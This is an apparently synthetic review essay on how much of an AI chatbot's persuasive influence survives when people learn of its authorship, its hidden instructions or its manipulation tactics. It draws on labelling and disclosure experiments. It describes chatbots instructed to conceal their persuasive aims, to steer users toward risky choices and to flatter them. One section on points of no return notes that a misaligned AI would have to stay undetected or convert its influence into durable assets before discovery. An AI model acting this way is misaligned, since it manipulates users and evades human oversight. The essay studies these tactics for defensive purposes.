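# How influence won by AI persuasion holds up once it is detected

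## What it means for influence to be lost when it is exposed

Conversational AI systems can change what people believe and do. Sometimes people learn only later that they were talking to a machine, or what its operator wanted from them. The system may then lose all, some, or none of its influence over them.

Cicero, an AI system that Meta presented in 2022, plays Diplomacy, a strategy game in which seven players bargain in private messages and compete for territory. It came first in an online tournament of eight games against 21 people, who learned only afterwards that one of their opponents was an AI (Burtell and Woodside, *Artificial Influence*, 2023). Suppose one of these players had agreed to an alliance because Cicero proposed it. After the announcement she cannot replay the game, but she may refuse to deal with Cicero again. She may also still think the alliance was a good idea, since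 she could check the reasons for it on the board.

### What people learn and what they can take back

Exposure is the moment people learn a hidden fact about a persuasion attempt. Cicero's opponents, for example, learned that an AI had written the messages. *Authorship disclosure* tells people only that an AI wrote the messages. *Intent disclosure* tells them what the AI was instructed to make them believe or do. A *corrective debrief*, given after the persuasion, tells people that they were misled and rebuts the false claims one by one.

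Learning that a machine wrote an argument, that it was meant to persuade, or that it contains falsehoods gives a person different grounds for changing her mind. Machine authorship is no evidence against an argument, so if she gives up her belief on learning of it, the belief probably depended on her assuming that a human was speaking. Intent to persuade is better evidence, because a speaker instructed to win has a reason to leave out inconvenient facts, although the facts it did mention may all be true. Only learning that a claim is false bears directly on the content.

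Someone who discovers the influence can drop the belief, stop trusting the source, or try to reverse a decision she has already made. People may lose trust in a source, or act against it, while keeping the belief it promoted. This loss of trust or hostile action is *backlash*, and on its own it is poor evidence that the persuasion has worn off. Decisions can also outlast both belief and trust. Someone who transfers money on a chatbot's advice may stop believing it the next morning, but the money is still gone unless a bank or a court gets it back. *Conversion* is using influence to obtain something that no longer depends on anyone staying persuaded, such as a decision, an office, money or hardware.

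### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is changing minds by any kind of communication. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. This usage follows Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study with 10,101 participants. They contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which has open goals and succeeds only if the evidence holds up to the listener's scrutiny, and they treat deception (deliberately causing false beliefs) as a special case of manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) makes a similar distinction and stresses that manipulators often hide their intentions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. Burtell and Woodside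 count as persuasion any process by which an AI system alters its users' beliefs, including changes that its designers never intended.

I don't think we can conclude that exposure destroys all the influence gained through manipulation and no other influence, even if every manipulator relied on concealment.

A covert campaign can consist of accurate facts, which people still have after they learn of the campaign. In one condition of the DeepMind experiments, the model pursued a hidden goal but was instructed not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. Akbulut and colleagues also found that how often a model behaved manipulatively did not consistently predict how much it influenced people. Some of the shift after a manipulative conversation may therefore come from ordinary argument.

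### Why some influence outlives its source

Long before chatbots existed, social psychologists were asking what makes a change of mind last. Kelman (1958), in *Compliance, identification, and internalization*, separated three processes by which people accept influence. He had come to find the older division between public conformity and private acceptance too crude. *Processes of Opinion Change* (Kelman, 1961) explained that accounts of "brainwashing" in Chinese prisons fitted neither category, because the prisoners' beliefs really changed but the new beliefs still depended on outside support.

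In *compliance*, a person goes along to gain a reward or approval, or to avoid punishment. Someone who complies by voicing "correct" opinions to keep a government job will do so only where the employer might notice. In *identification*, a person adopts a belief because it belongs to a relationship that forms part of how she sees herself. She holds it sincerely, in private as well as in public, but gives it up if it no longer helps her keep a satisfying relationship. In *internalisation*, she accepts the content because it fits her values or solves a problem she has, and the belief gradually becomes independent of whoever supplied it. Internalisation need not be rational, so a false belief can become as firmly held as a true one. Kelman, for example, counts a racist attitude that fits a paranoid view of the world as internalised.

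Kelman (2006), in *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, describes the original test. Black first-year college students heard one of four recorded interviews about an aspect of the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. One speaker seemed to have power over rewards, another seemed attractive, another seemed credible, and the fourth seemed none of these. The students then filled in three questionnaires: one with the speaker observing and prominent in their minds, one with the speaker prominent but not observing, and one with neither. Change produced by the powerful speaker depended on observation, change produced by the attractive speaker depended on prominence, and the credible speaker's effect depended on neither.

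The experiment took the speakers out of sight but did not discredit them. It therefore did not test exposure, in which students would learn that the credible speaker had been lying.

In *The Bases of Social Power*, French and Raven (1959) distinguish expert power from informational influence. Expert power requires the listener to think that the expert knows the answer and is telling the truth. Informational influence comes from the message itself, from the logic of an argument or from facts that seem self-evident. Beliefs taken from an expert are relatively dependent on the expert at first, though they may become less so with time. Information produces a more independent change from the start.

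They illustrate dependence with factory workers who each normally make 100 pieces a day. A supervisor orders more, and each worker's output rises to 115. The supervisor then leaves for a week. One worker drops back to 100, so the whole increase depended on the supervisor. Another drops to 110, so only 5 of the 15 extra pieces depended on the supervisor.

Together, these theories imply that influence based on trust in the source should weaken when the source is discredited, while influence based on an argument the person has adopted need not. Credibility complicates this prediction because Kelman links it to internalisation, while French and Raven make trust in an expert's honesty a condition of the expert's power. The two views are compatible if credibility leads the listener to consider a claim, which she then may or may not work into her own reasons. Exposure should do more damage if she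 has not.

People take many of an argument's premises on trust. A reader who finds a chatbot's reasoning convincing has usually not checked the statistics in it. French and Raven write that the initial acceptance of a message's content seems to rest on the standing of its source. So an argument that feels like one's own may still contain premises that depend on the speaker's honesty, and a corrective debrief can remove those premises when disclosing authorship would leave them in place.

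### Measuring what remains

The *retained share* puts a number on how much influence survives:

retained share = persuasive effect with exposure ÷ persuasive effect without exposure

Suppose people who don't talk to a chatbot rate a policy at 50 on average, people who talk to it rate the policy at 60, and people who talk to it and learn what it was doing rate the policy at 54. The chatbot's effect is 10 points without exposure and 4 points with it, so the retained share is 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4. The share is 1 if no influence is lost and 0 if all of it is. By the same calculation, French and Raven's workers retained 0 and about 0.67 of the increase, though their supervisor had only left the room and nothing had been exposed.

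On a 0–100 attitude scale, people rate their agreement with a statement from not at all to completely. Random assignment puts people into groups by chance, so apart from luck the groups differ only in how the experimenters treat them. A confidence interval is a range around an estimate that allows for this luck; a 90% interval comes from a method that would capture the true value in about 90 of 100 repetitions. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) estimates the effect of an AI label on a chatbot's persuasiveness at 0.06 points, with a 90% interval from −1.97 to 2.08. The label may have raised or lowered persuasiveness by a point or two, but a large effect would fit the data poorly.

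The retained share can be hard to interpret. It can fall below 0 if people end up further from the promoted view than they began, or rise above 1 if exposure strengthens the effect. When the original effect is small, dividing by it lets noise change the ratio greatly. The share also covers only the outcome that the researchers measured, usually a stated belief. Akbulut and colleagues also asked participants for commitments, including commitments of money, but most attitude studies use only rating scales.

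Experimenters can disclose a source before or after the message, and the timing also matters because a warning beforehand differs from a discovery.

### Two experiments that complicate the prediction

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale students identical articles attributed to different sources. One article, on atomic submarines, was attributed either to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Opinions moved towards the article's position in a net 23.0% of cases with a trusted source and 6.6% with a distrusted one. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a rough retained share of 0.29, but because there was no neutral source, this ratio combines the benefit of a trusted source with the penalty of a distrusted one. Students learned about as many facts from trusted sources as from distrusted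 ones, scoring 84.0% and 81.5% on a quiz.

Four weeks later the gap had closed. Agreement with the trusted sources had dropped and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen, leaving net changes of roughly 12% and 14%. Psychologists call the delayed rise the sleeper effect. The main analysis used only 61 students, but French and Raven describe a later experiment that helps explain the result. When researchers reminded people who the distrusted source was, opinion moved away from its position again. People had apparently stopped connecting the claim with its source. A retained share measured on the day of exposure may therefore understate the influence that remains a month later, unless something keeps the source in mind.

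The second experiment compares early and late disclosure. Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026), in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, randomly assigned 435 people to read versions of an invented news story about dead fish and a closed waterworks. A named man blamed a pharmaceutical company for dumping chemicals, and another man later retracted the accusation. Some participants learned before reading the accusation that its source was a reliable journalist or an unreliable blogger. Others learned this only after reading it and answering questions about it. Learning early that the source was an unreliable blogger weakened belief in the accusation. Learning this late had no detectable effect on belief, even though participants in the late groups also rated the blogger as less credible than the journalist.

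That is a problem for the first half of the prediction, because exposure always comes after the persuasion. Hey and colleagues favour the explanation that readers had already built the accusation into their understanding of the event. If so, a claim might stop depending on its source within minutes. But participants learned only that the blogger had misled people before, a much milder discovery than learning that he was lying to them now, and the researchers waited 45 minutes so that any immediate reaction could fade. The retraction, which addressed the accusation itself, did reduce agreement with it, but retractions in such experiments commonly leave some of the original influence in place.

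### Why this matters for a point of no return

A *point of no return* is the time after which people can no longer prevent a catastrophe, even if the catastrophe comes much later. Some researchers worry that a *misaligned AI*, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, could help bring about such a point by influencing people. Burtell and Woodside warn that highly persuasive systems could contribute to humans losing control of their future, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions manipulation as a way for AI systems to evade oversight. If people withdraw their support once they discover the influence, an AI that relies on persuasion alone has to stay undetected or convert its influence into something more durable before anyone notices. If much of the influence survives discovery, people could know what had happened and still fail to act in time.

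## Labelling a persuasive message as AI-written

Labelling a message as AI-written is the mildest way to expose AI persuasion and the easiest to study. Researchers give readers the same message, tell only some of them that an AI wrote it, and compare how far each group's opinions move. Most of this work uses static text, such as policy arguments, news articles and headlines, with labels like those the European Union's AI Act requires.

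### One message, three labels

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, tested AI labels on 1,601 Americans. In June 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote one message on each of four policy topics: climate geoengineering, drug imports, salaries for college athletes, and the liability of social media platforms. The researchers prompted it to use evidence and expert endorsements, then corrected its factual errors by hand. They picked topics on which few people hold firm views so that the messages could persuade people, since otherwise a label would have no effect to reduce.

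Participants rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100, read a message about it, and rated their support again. The study randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group read that an "expert AI model" had generated the message, another read that a human policy expert had written it, and the third read nothing about the author.

On average, the messages shifted support by 9.74 points. Support rose 0.11 points more with the AI label than with no label (95% CI −1.73 to 1.96) and 1.04 points less than with the human-expert label (95% CI −2.89 to 0.80). Both intervals include zero. The labels also did not significantly affect how accurate participants thought the message was or how willing they were to share it. Disbelief in the labels can't explain these results, since 92.0% of the people who saw a label believed it.

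The retained share for the AI label is about 1.01, with a range of roughly 0.82 to 1.20, if 9.74 points is taken as the effect without exposure. The label may have reduced the messages' effect by up to a fifth, but a larger reduction would fit the data poorly.

However, that comparison probably understates the effect of exposure. In the group without a label, only 39% of participants thought a human had written the message, while 31% already thought it was an AI and the rest were unsure. Learning that an AI wrote the message can only surprise people who had assumed otherwise. The human-expert group is a better stand-in for those people, although its members may also have given extra weight to an expert. The retained share is about 0.89 when measured against that group. It drops to about 0.81 among participants who believed their label, where the gap was 1.82 points (−3.74 to 0.10). The 0.81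 figure needs some caution, because excluding participants who disbelieved their label removed 57 people from the human-expert group and only 29 from the AI group, so group membership was no longer purely random. The researchers had sized the experiment to detect a difference of 3 points, so it could have missed a real penalty of one or two points.

Older participants did react to the label: their support rose 3.13 points less when the stated author was an AI than when it was a human expert (−5.80 to −0.46), a gap of about a third of the average shift. The result remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Political party, education, prior knowledge of the topic and experience with AI tools made no detectable difference.

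All these data date from 1 and 2 July 2024, and both the models and the public's experience of them have changed a great deal since. The participants came from Prolific, a survey site whose users are relatively familiar with AI-written text. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (2025), a policy brief on the experiment, concludes that labels may make content more transparent but that lawmakers worried about AI persuasion will need other measures as well.

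### Lower accuracy ratings, unchanged support

A label can also make people doubt a text without changing their opinion of the policy it describes. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed 3,861 British adults an article, styled as a BBC News page, about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. For about half the participants, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence saying that ChatGPT had generated the report. The experiment ran in mid-2024 with a sample drawn from randomly selected postal addresses, which represents the public better than volunteers on a survey site do.

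The label lowered accuracy ratings by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, or about 4% of the scale's range. Interest in learning more about basic income fell by about 3% of its range. Support for the policy fell by 0.022 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Headlines lose a similar amount of credibility. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, an AI label lowered ratings of accuracy and willingness to share by 2.66 percentage points, whether the headline was true or false and whether a human or an AI had written it. Labelling a headline false lowered the ratings by 9.33 points.

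Their second experiment tested what readers take "AI-generated" to mean. The label had no detectable effect on ratings among participants who were told that a journalist had written the article and AI had only polished it, or that AI had written a first draft from the journalist's sources. It lowered ratings among those told that AI had picked the topic and written everything, and by about as much among those given no explanation. Readers who see only the label apparently assume that no human checked the text. Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure* similarly reports that people found "AI-generated" messages less credible than "AI-assisted" ones.

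Two meta-analyses found that labelling news as AI-written causes a small average loss of credibility. Kim, Lee and Park combined 31 studies and found a significant loss for both the source and the message. Wang and Huang, in *The Impact of Machine Authorship on News Audience Perceptions*, combined 30 experiments and found that overall evaluations of the news did not suffer, except on social and political topics. But in an experiment with 433 people, Lin and Zhang found that disclosing AI authorship made correct science texts less credible and incorrect ones more credible.

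Readers can rate an article as less accurate without changing their opinion of the policy it supports, because they may suspect that it contains mistakes and still find its main case for basic income sound. Wang and colleagues also point out that support for a policy tends to rest on long-standing political views, which a single article rarely shifts.

If one article rarely shifts support, participants in this experiment may not have been persuaded at all, so the label may have had no influence to remove. The experiment can't rule this out, because every participant read an article and nobody rated the policy beforehand. For the same reason, it can't show what share of an article's influence survives labelling. Gallegos and colleagues provide better evidence on opinions, because their messages demonstrably changed people's views.

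A small loss of credibility could have reduced persuasion in every one of these studies by too little to detect. If a reader who trusts a message 4% less also changes their view 4% less, a 10-point shift would shrink by 0.4 points, far too little for an experiment built to detect a 3-point difference.

The two experiments had different results for perceived accuracy, with Gallegos and colleagues finding no significant drop. The wording of the labels may be part of the reason, since theirs described an expert AI and the British one just named ChatGPT. Familiarity with AI may matter too. About half of the British participants had first read a short introduction to generative AI and its use in journalism. The results imply that the label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by roughly 0.08 points among them, compared with 0.24 points among everyone else. Wang and colleagues suggest that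 the introduction made AI writing seem more normal. If so, the penalty may well have shrunk since 2024.

### Messages that an AI label did weaken

Some messages lose more influence when labelled. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025) tested warning labels on social media posts with AI-generated images. In its two experiments, labels reduced belief in the image's implied claim by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations, and willingness to share the posts by 0.15 and 0.11. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread, and researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small.

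An image seems to show that something happened because a camera would have had to be there. Learning that an AI made the image removes that evidence, so the label gives people a reason to doubt that the event happened. A written argument for paying college athletes doesn't depend on its author in this way.

Labelling also made stories somewhat less persuasive. *Can AI tell good stories?* (Chu and Liu, 2024) reports three experiments comparing stories from earlier persuasion research with versions written by ChatGPT. When readers thought an AI was the author, they became less absorbed in the story, argued against it more, and ended up with beliefs less in line with it. This is one of the few studies of text in which a label clearly reduced persuasion itself. Poor writing does not explain the effect, since ChatGPT's stories generally provoked less counterargument than the human ones. Perhaps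 a story persuades partly by keeping the reader from arguing, and a label interrupts that.

An AI label does not always make readers rate a story lower. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave 254 people a piece of fiction of about 200 words and found no reliable effect of the label on enjoyment, perceived creativity or willingness to recommend it. They did not test whether the fiction changed anyone's beliefs. Participants who liked AI more were more willing to recommend a story with an AI label.

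Evidence on advice and health messages is mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people were more willing to act on a language model's legal advice than on a lawyer's when they did not know the source. Labelling the source removed this difference. In another experiment in the survey, disclosure made the adviser seem less competent, but people were just as willing to use the advice. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (2026) reviews work by Ji and Zhang, who found that an AI label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments partly offset this effect.

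By far the largest differences come from Teigen, Madsen and colleagues (2024), in *Persuasiveness of arguments with AI-source labels*. They used GPT-4 to write short arguments about invented subjects, such as a stomach drug called Celunova, and put them into dialogues between fictional people. The 199 British participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely the person in the dialogue was to be persuaded. The average ratings were:

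| Stated source | Health | Finance | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 76.8 | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Average UK citizen | 71.2 | 62.7 | 66.5 |
| AI trained on the subject | 57.3 | 55.0 | 61.7 |
| AI | 55.8 | 49.8 | 54.6 |

A doctor's endorsement of the drug scored 21 points higher than the same text from an AI. In politics, the difference between the ordinary citizen and the plain AI was not quite statistically significant.

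These numbers are hard to compare with a 9.74-point shift in people's own opinions, because participants were predicting how somebody else would react and may expect labels to matter more than they do. In Altay and Gilardi's first experiment, around 60% of participants thought AI labels would lower their own ratings of headlines, yet the average drop was under 3 points. The Celunova experiment is good evidence that people think what an AI says should count for less, but much weaker evidence that they would discount it themselves.

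*Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* (2025) summarises the broadest evidence on attitudes, a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 participants. AI and human communicators were equally good at changing attitudes and behaviour, but AI was worse at changing intentions. This comparison is broader than a test of the effect of labelling one fixed text, but it gives little reason to expect a large hidden effect on attitudes.

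### Why the policy messages lost so little

Perhaps readers judged the argument and paid little attention to its author. The results for the human-expert label fit this idea. Messages with that label raised support only about 1.15 points more than messages with no label, based on the difference between the two estimates.

An experiment with a misleading article also supports this explanation. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT write a one-sided case for trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and the rich end up benefiting everyone. The header named either ChatGPT or a human, Alex Kennedy, as the author. The article moved readers towards its position under both names, compared with people who had read about a retiring radio host, and the stated author made no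 significant difference. Some participants first read a passage explaining why AI systems produce biased or false information. They trusted AI-generated information less afterwards, but the article still influenced them about as much. In a second experiment, a rebuttal of the article's content did reduce its influence.

People can come to think less of AI in general without thinking less of the AI-written article they are reading. Lower credibility ratings are therefore a poor guide to how much influence a message has lost.

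But readers do pay some attention to who wrote a message. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports that source labels bias people's judgements of fallacious arguments, and that its participants strongly preferred comments from humans to those from AI. Authors also mattered to Hovland and Weiss's students, but those students had reason to suspect deceit from a source like *Pravda*. The label "An AI wrote this" gives no comparable reason, at least to most Americans in 2024. It may have failed because it did little to discredit the source. If so, the null result is weaker evidence of how people would respond to a source they had reason to think dishonest.

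Gallegos and colleagues suggest that factual, evidence-based messages may be unusually resistant to labels, since such messages tend to persuade people regardless of who wrote them. Accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because the trickle-down article was misleading and the author's name still made no difference. The style of the messages is a more promising explanation. Both experiments used essays that laid out reasons, whereas the clearest losses of belief came from images and stories. An experiment by Toff and Simon, mentioned by Altay and Gilardi, is consistent with this. Labelling news articles made readers trust them less, but the effect was much smaller when readers could see the list of sources the AI had used. Gallegos and colleagues expect labels to matter more if AI persuasion becomes more personal or imitates human appeals. One result in the 2024 survey goes against this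 expectation, since messages tailored to the reader's personality were about as persuasive when people knew that an AI had written them.

None of these experiments directly tested the role of polarisation. Choosing topics on which people had weak opinions made it easier to detect a difference between labels, because there was more persuasion for a label to reduce. It may also have excluded the people most likely to use the label, since someone who already opposes a policy has a motive to dismiss an argument for it, and the label gives them an excuse. Wang and Huang found a larger penalty for social and political news, which is consistent with this, but they measured how people evaluated the news, not whether their opinions changed.

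The word "expert" is probably not why messages labelled as AI-written kept their influence. In the Celunova experiment, describing the AI as trained on the subject brought no significant gain over just calling it an AI. Spearing and colleagues' header named ChatGPT without describing it as an expert, and the article lost no detectable influence, much like the labelled chatbot in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*.

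A more serious difficulty is that participants in the American experiment knew the stated author when they judged the message, whereas people who detect AI persuasion afterwards have already been persuaded. The British label was closer to this situation because it appeared at the end of the article, but readers still saw it before answering any questions. If AI authorship affects readers the way the unreliable blogger did in Hey and colleagues' experiment, a late discovery should have even less effect than an early label, and the null result would also apply to late discovery.

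Prompt discovery can still reduce a message's influence if it gives people a reason to distrust the source. In *Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation*, Ecker, Prike and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of discrediting a source straight after it made a false claim. According to Spearing and colleagues, people relied less on the claim when told that the source had a conflict of interest or a poor track record.

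An open label also differs from a real discovery in that it leaves no concealment to uncover. A person who finds out that an operator passed an AI off as a human learns something about the operator's honesty, which she would not learn from an open label. The participants who read the "human expert" label were deceived in roughly this way, but Gallegos and colleagues told them the true author only after they had answered the last question about the policy.

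## Showing people a chatbot's hidden instructions

An AI label shows that an AI wrote a message, but not what the message is for. A chatbot's operator often states that purpose in instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts and that users normally don't see. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr showed these instructions to some people but not others, and compared how much the chatbot persuaded each group.

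### One chatbot and three disclosures

The participants were 1,500 British adults recruited in the last week of July 2026. Each rated one of 60 policies from 0 to 100, chatted with a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that argued for the policy, and then rated it again. The bot's instructions were to persuade with facts, studies and expert opinion, and not to reveal that persuasion was its goal.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group saw no disclosure. Another saw a card before the chat, and a banner during it, saying that their conversation partner was an AI. The third saw the same card with a disclosure of intent added. It said that the bot had instructions to change their opinion and to hide this aim, named the position it would argue for, and quoted the instructions to hide the aim word for word. The bot had no information about which group it was talking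 to.

| What participants saw | Average shift towards the policy | Retained share |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 points | – |
| AI label | 13.1 points | 1.04 |
| AI label and instructions | 6.3 points | 0.50 |

After adjustment for people's starting attitudes, seeing the instructions reduced the shift by 6.77 points compared with no disclosure (95% CI 4.36 to 9.19). If the shift without disclosure is taken as 12.6 points, the retained share is 0.46, with a range of roughly 0.27 to 0.65.

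The 12.6 points may be slightly too high, because every participant talked to the bot and people sometimes change their answers for other reasons, such as wanting to please the researchers. If 2 of the points in each group had nothing to do with the bot's arguments, the retained share would drop from 0.46 to 0.36. The 6.77-point loss is more reliable because it comes from comparing randomly assigned groups.

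Some participants also missed the disclosure, since only 79.1% of those who saw the instructions could recall afterwards that the card had revealed the bot's aim. If the disclosure had no effect on the others, it reduced the shift by about 8.6 points among those who recalled it, and around a third of the shift would remain.

The AI label had little chance of working, because 98–99% of participants in every group knew they were talking to an AI. In the group without a label, 29.5% remembered seeing one. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, readers of static policy messages were much less sure who had written them, yet a label made no detectable difference there either.

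An automated fact-check of 12,681 claims the bot made in the conversations rated 95.7% as accurate, so people who saw the instructions were discounting information that was largely true. Disclosing intent would presumably reduce the influence of an honest public health campaign too.

The researchers picked policies on which an earlier experiment had found strong persuasion, so the size of the loss may differ on topics where people are harder to persuade. But they estimated that the disclosure reduced persuasion on all 60 policies.

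People who read the instructions also turned somewhat against the campaign behind the bot. Compared with people who saw only the AI label, they rated its methods 0.34 points less acceptable on a seven-point scale and supported penalties against it 0.35 points more strongly. But after disclosure, people who started out neutral on the policy still gave the methods an estimated acceptability rating of about 4.5, slightly above the midpoint of the scale.

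### Why knowing the aim makes people resist

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain the result with the persuasion knowledge model, which Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed in 1994. People learn over their lives how advertisers, salespeople and politicians try to influence them, and a remark takes on a different meaning when they recognise it as a tactic. Someone who realises that a striking statistic was chosen to win her over may start to wonder what the speaker left out. An AI label does not reveal a motive, so it does not necessarily set off this process.

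Jack Brehm's 1966 theory of reactance puts more weight on motivation. A person who feels that somebody is threatening her freedom to make up her own mind wants to restore that freedom. She may reject the message or even move toward the opposite view, however good the arguments are. Psychologists usually look for reactance in a combination of anger and counterarguing, which means mentally arguing against the message.

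The British results fit persuasion knowledge better. Compared with the AI label alone, showing people the instructions raised counterarguing by 0.49 points and perceived manipulation by 0.62 points, both on seven-point scales. Anger rose by only 0.13 points (95% CI −0.02 to 0.27) and stayed near the bottom of the scale in every group. On average, people who had read the instructions still moved towards the bot's position.

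It is less clear that counterarguing caused the resistance. Participants reported how much they had counterargued after rating the policy for the second time, so not having changed their minds may have led some to remember arguing more. The chat logs help a little because they record what people wrote before that rating. Among participants who had seen the instructions, 15.5% wrote phrases such as "I disagree" or "not convinced", compared with 7.1% of those who had seen no disclosure.

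The disclosure revealed the bot's intent, its method and its orders to hide both its goal and its attempt to persuade all at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Some participants, for instance, may have objected mainly to the concealment and might have accepted a bot that openly argued for a policy.

Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a simpler warning in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. It said only that language models can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively. Across two experiments, 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a chatbot that usually argued against their own view. Warnings given beforehand reduced the change in their attitudes by 48.1% (95% CI 36.8 to 59.5), a retained share of about 0.52. Some participants in the second experiment were also told which position the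 bot would push, but this made no detectable difference. Reminding people that a chatbot can have an aim may therefore be enough for a large reduction, without revealing what the aim is or that it was concealed.

However, the figure of 48.1% depends on how the results are averaged. Orchinik and Rand calculated a percentage reduction for each topic or style of argument and then combined the percentages. In points, the average reduction was 2.06, and attitudes in the groups without a warning moved by an average of 8.42, which makes the reduction about a quarter. The 8.42 figure is very imprecise, with an interval from 0.50 to 16.34, so the lower figure doesn't refute the higher one, but "about half" is less certain than its interval suggests.

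### Warnings during the conversation

All of these disclosures came before the bot made any arguments. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (October 2026) tested warnings that arrived partway through a conversation. Its 488 American participants asked a chatbot for advice without knowing it had a harmful aim. For example, if someone asked about managing money, it might nudge them towards risky decisions.

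For 238 participants, a tool called DISARM interrupted the conversation after the bot's third reply. It warned them that the chatbot could be manipulative and tagged the earlier replies that used a manipulative tactic. From then on, they could open any tagged reply to see the phrase in question, the name of the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve. All participants in the study sent seven to ten messages.

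Beliefs moved 15.30 points towards the bot's aim without the tool and 3.30 points with it, so the retained share is 0.22. Given the uncertainty around the difference, that share could be anywhere from about zero to about a half.

Nobody rated their belief at the moment of the interruption, so the tool may have undone some of the early influence or only blocked what came later. If seven replies had contributed equally, the first three would have moved people by about 6.6 points, and a final shift of 3.30 would mean that the tool had reversed some of that influence. But there is no evidence that the replies contributed equally.

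After everyone had rated their beliefs again, the researchers revealed the bot's hidden aim and its manipulative instructions, which provides a rough test of later discovery. Among people who had not had the tool, the intention to act on the bot's advice fell from 4.24 to 3.63 on a seven-point scale. People who had received warnings during the conversation ended lower, at 2.81. Learning about the manipulation late therefore reduced the bot's influence on intentions but left more of it in place than earlier warnings did. The researchers did not measure beliefs again after the reveal, so it is unknown how much of the 15-point shift survived.

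General trust in AI fell in both groups. Agreement that AI assistants are honest about what they are trying to do dropped from 5.03 to 4.52 without the tool and from 4.83 to 4.26 with it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* attributes the decline to talking to a manipulative agent. But participants gave the second rating only after the researchers had revealed the manipulation, so the revelation may have caused much of the decline. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in trust in generative AI after their warnings. Learning that a chatbot has just tried to mislead you may well reduce trust more than hearing that chatbots sometimes do.

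DISARM read the bot's own plan for each reply, which a real tool would not have. When the researchers tried to detect the tactics from the conversation alone, their AI classifier's agreement with human annotators was at most 0.11, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The two annotators' agreement with each other was only 0.35 to 0.49. The experiment is good evidence of what happens when people learn about manipulation, but it gives little reason to expect that people will learn about it.

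A smaller experiment used a detector that worked from the conversation. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (*AI Watchdog*, 2026) gave 150 people two tasks, planning a trip and preparing a work presentation, with a chatbot that used tricks such as flattery and favouring particular brands. Without any warning, participants followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. Warnings at the moment of manipulation cut this to 53.7%. Briefing people beforehand had no significant effect, and neither did warnings that required a written response, but with about 30 people per group, the experiment could have missed sizeable effects.

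Participants could also flag replies as manipulative, but 80% never flagged one correctly. The warnings that changed their choices did not noticeably improve their flagging. People may reject a suspicious recommendation without being able to say what was wrong with it, which makes self-reported awareness a poor measure of protection.

### When a warning changes opinions of the chatbot but not its influence

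Sycophancy is the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified.

Some participants saw no banner above the chat, and others saw one saying only that the chatbot was AI. A third group's banner added that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a fourth group's also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being. The two sycophancy warnings made people trust the chatbot less and see it as less objective, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. The warnings did not significantly change how much people thought they had been in the right, or how willing they were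 to apologise or make amends.

The contrast between perception and influence is weaker than the title suggests. The warnings lowered people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, almost as much as they lowered perceived objectivity (0.11). Only the effect on perceived objectivity was statistically significant, but the estimates are too close to show that the effects differ. Ibrahim and colleagues had decided in advance to count a warning as ineffective only if the data ruled out an improvement of 0.15 or more. Only one of the four tests of influence for the two sycophancy warnings met that standard, the test of the harshest warning's effect on willingness to make amends.

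No one in this experiment talked to a non-sycophantic chatbot, so the retained share can't be calculated. If the flattery had raised people's belief that they were in the right by 0.2 standard deviations, for instance, a reduction of 0.09 would be nearly half of its effect. The study shows that any benefit from showing people the instructions was small in absolute terms.

A very small experiment suggests the same. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people wearing virtual-reality headsets debated a chatbot and were told halfway through that it could read their heart rate and pupil size. They rated the chatbot as less persuasive afterwards, but there was no detectable change in how far it moved their attitudes. Because the announcement always came at the same point, the lower ratings could also reflect tiredness or boredom.

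### What separates the warnings that work

Part of the answer is whether people learn anything new from a warning. They did from the hidden instructions but not from the British AI label. But people must have learned something from the sycophancy warnings too, because those warnings lowered trust in the chatbot.

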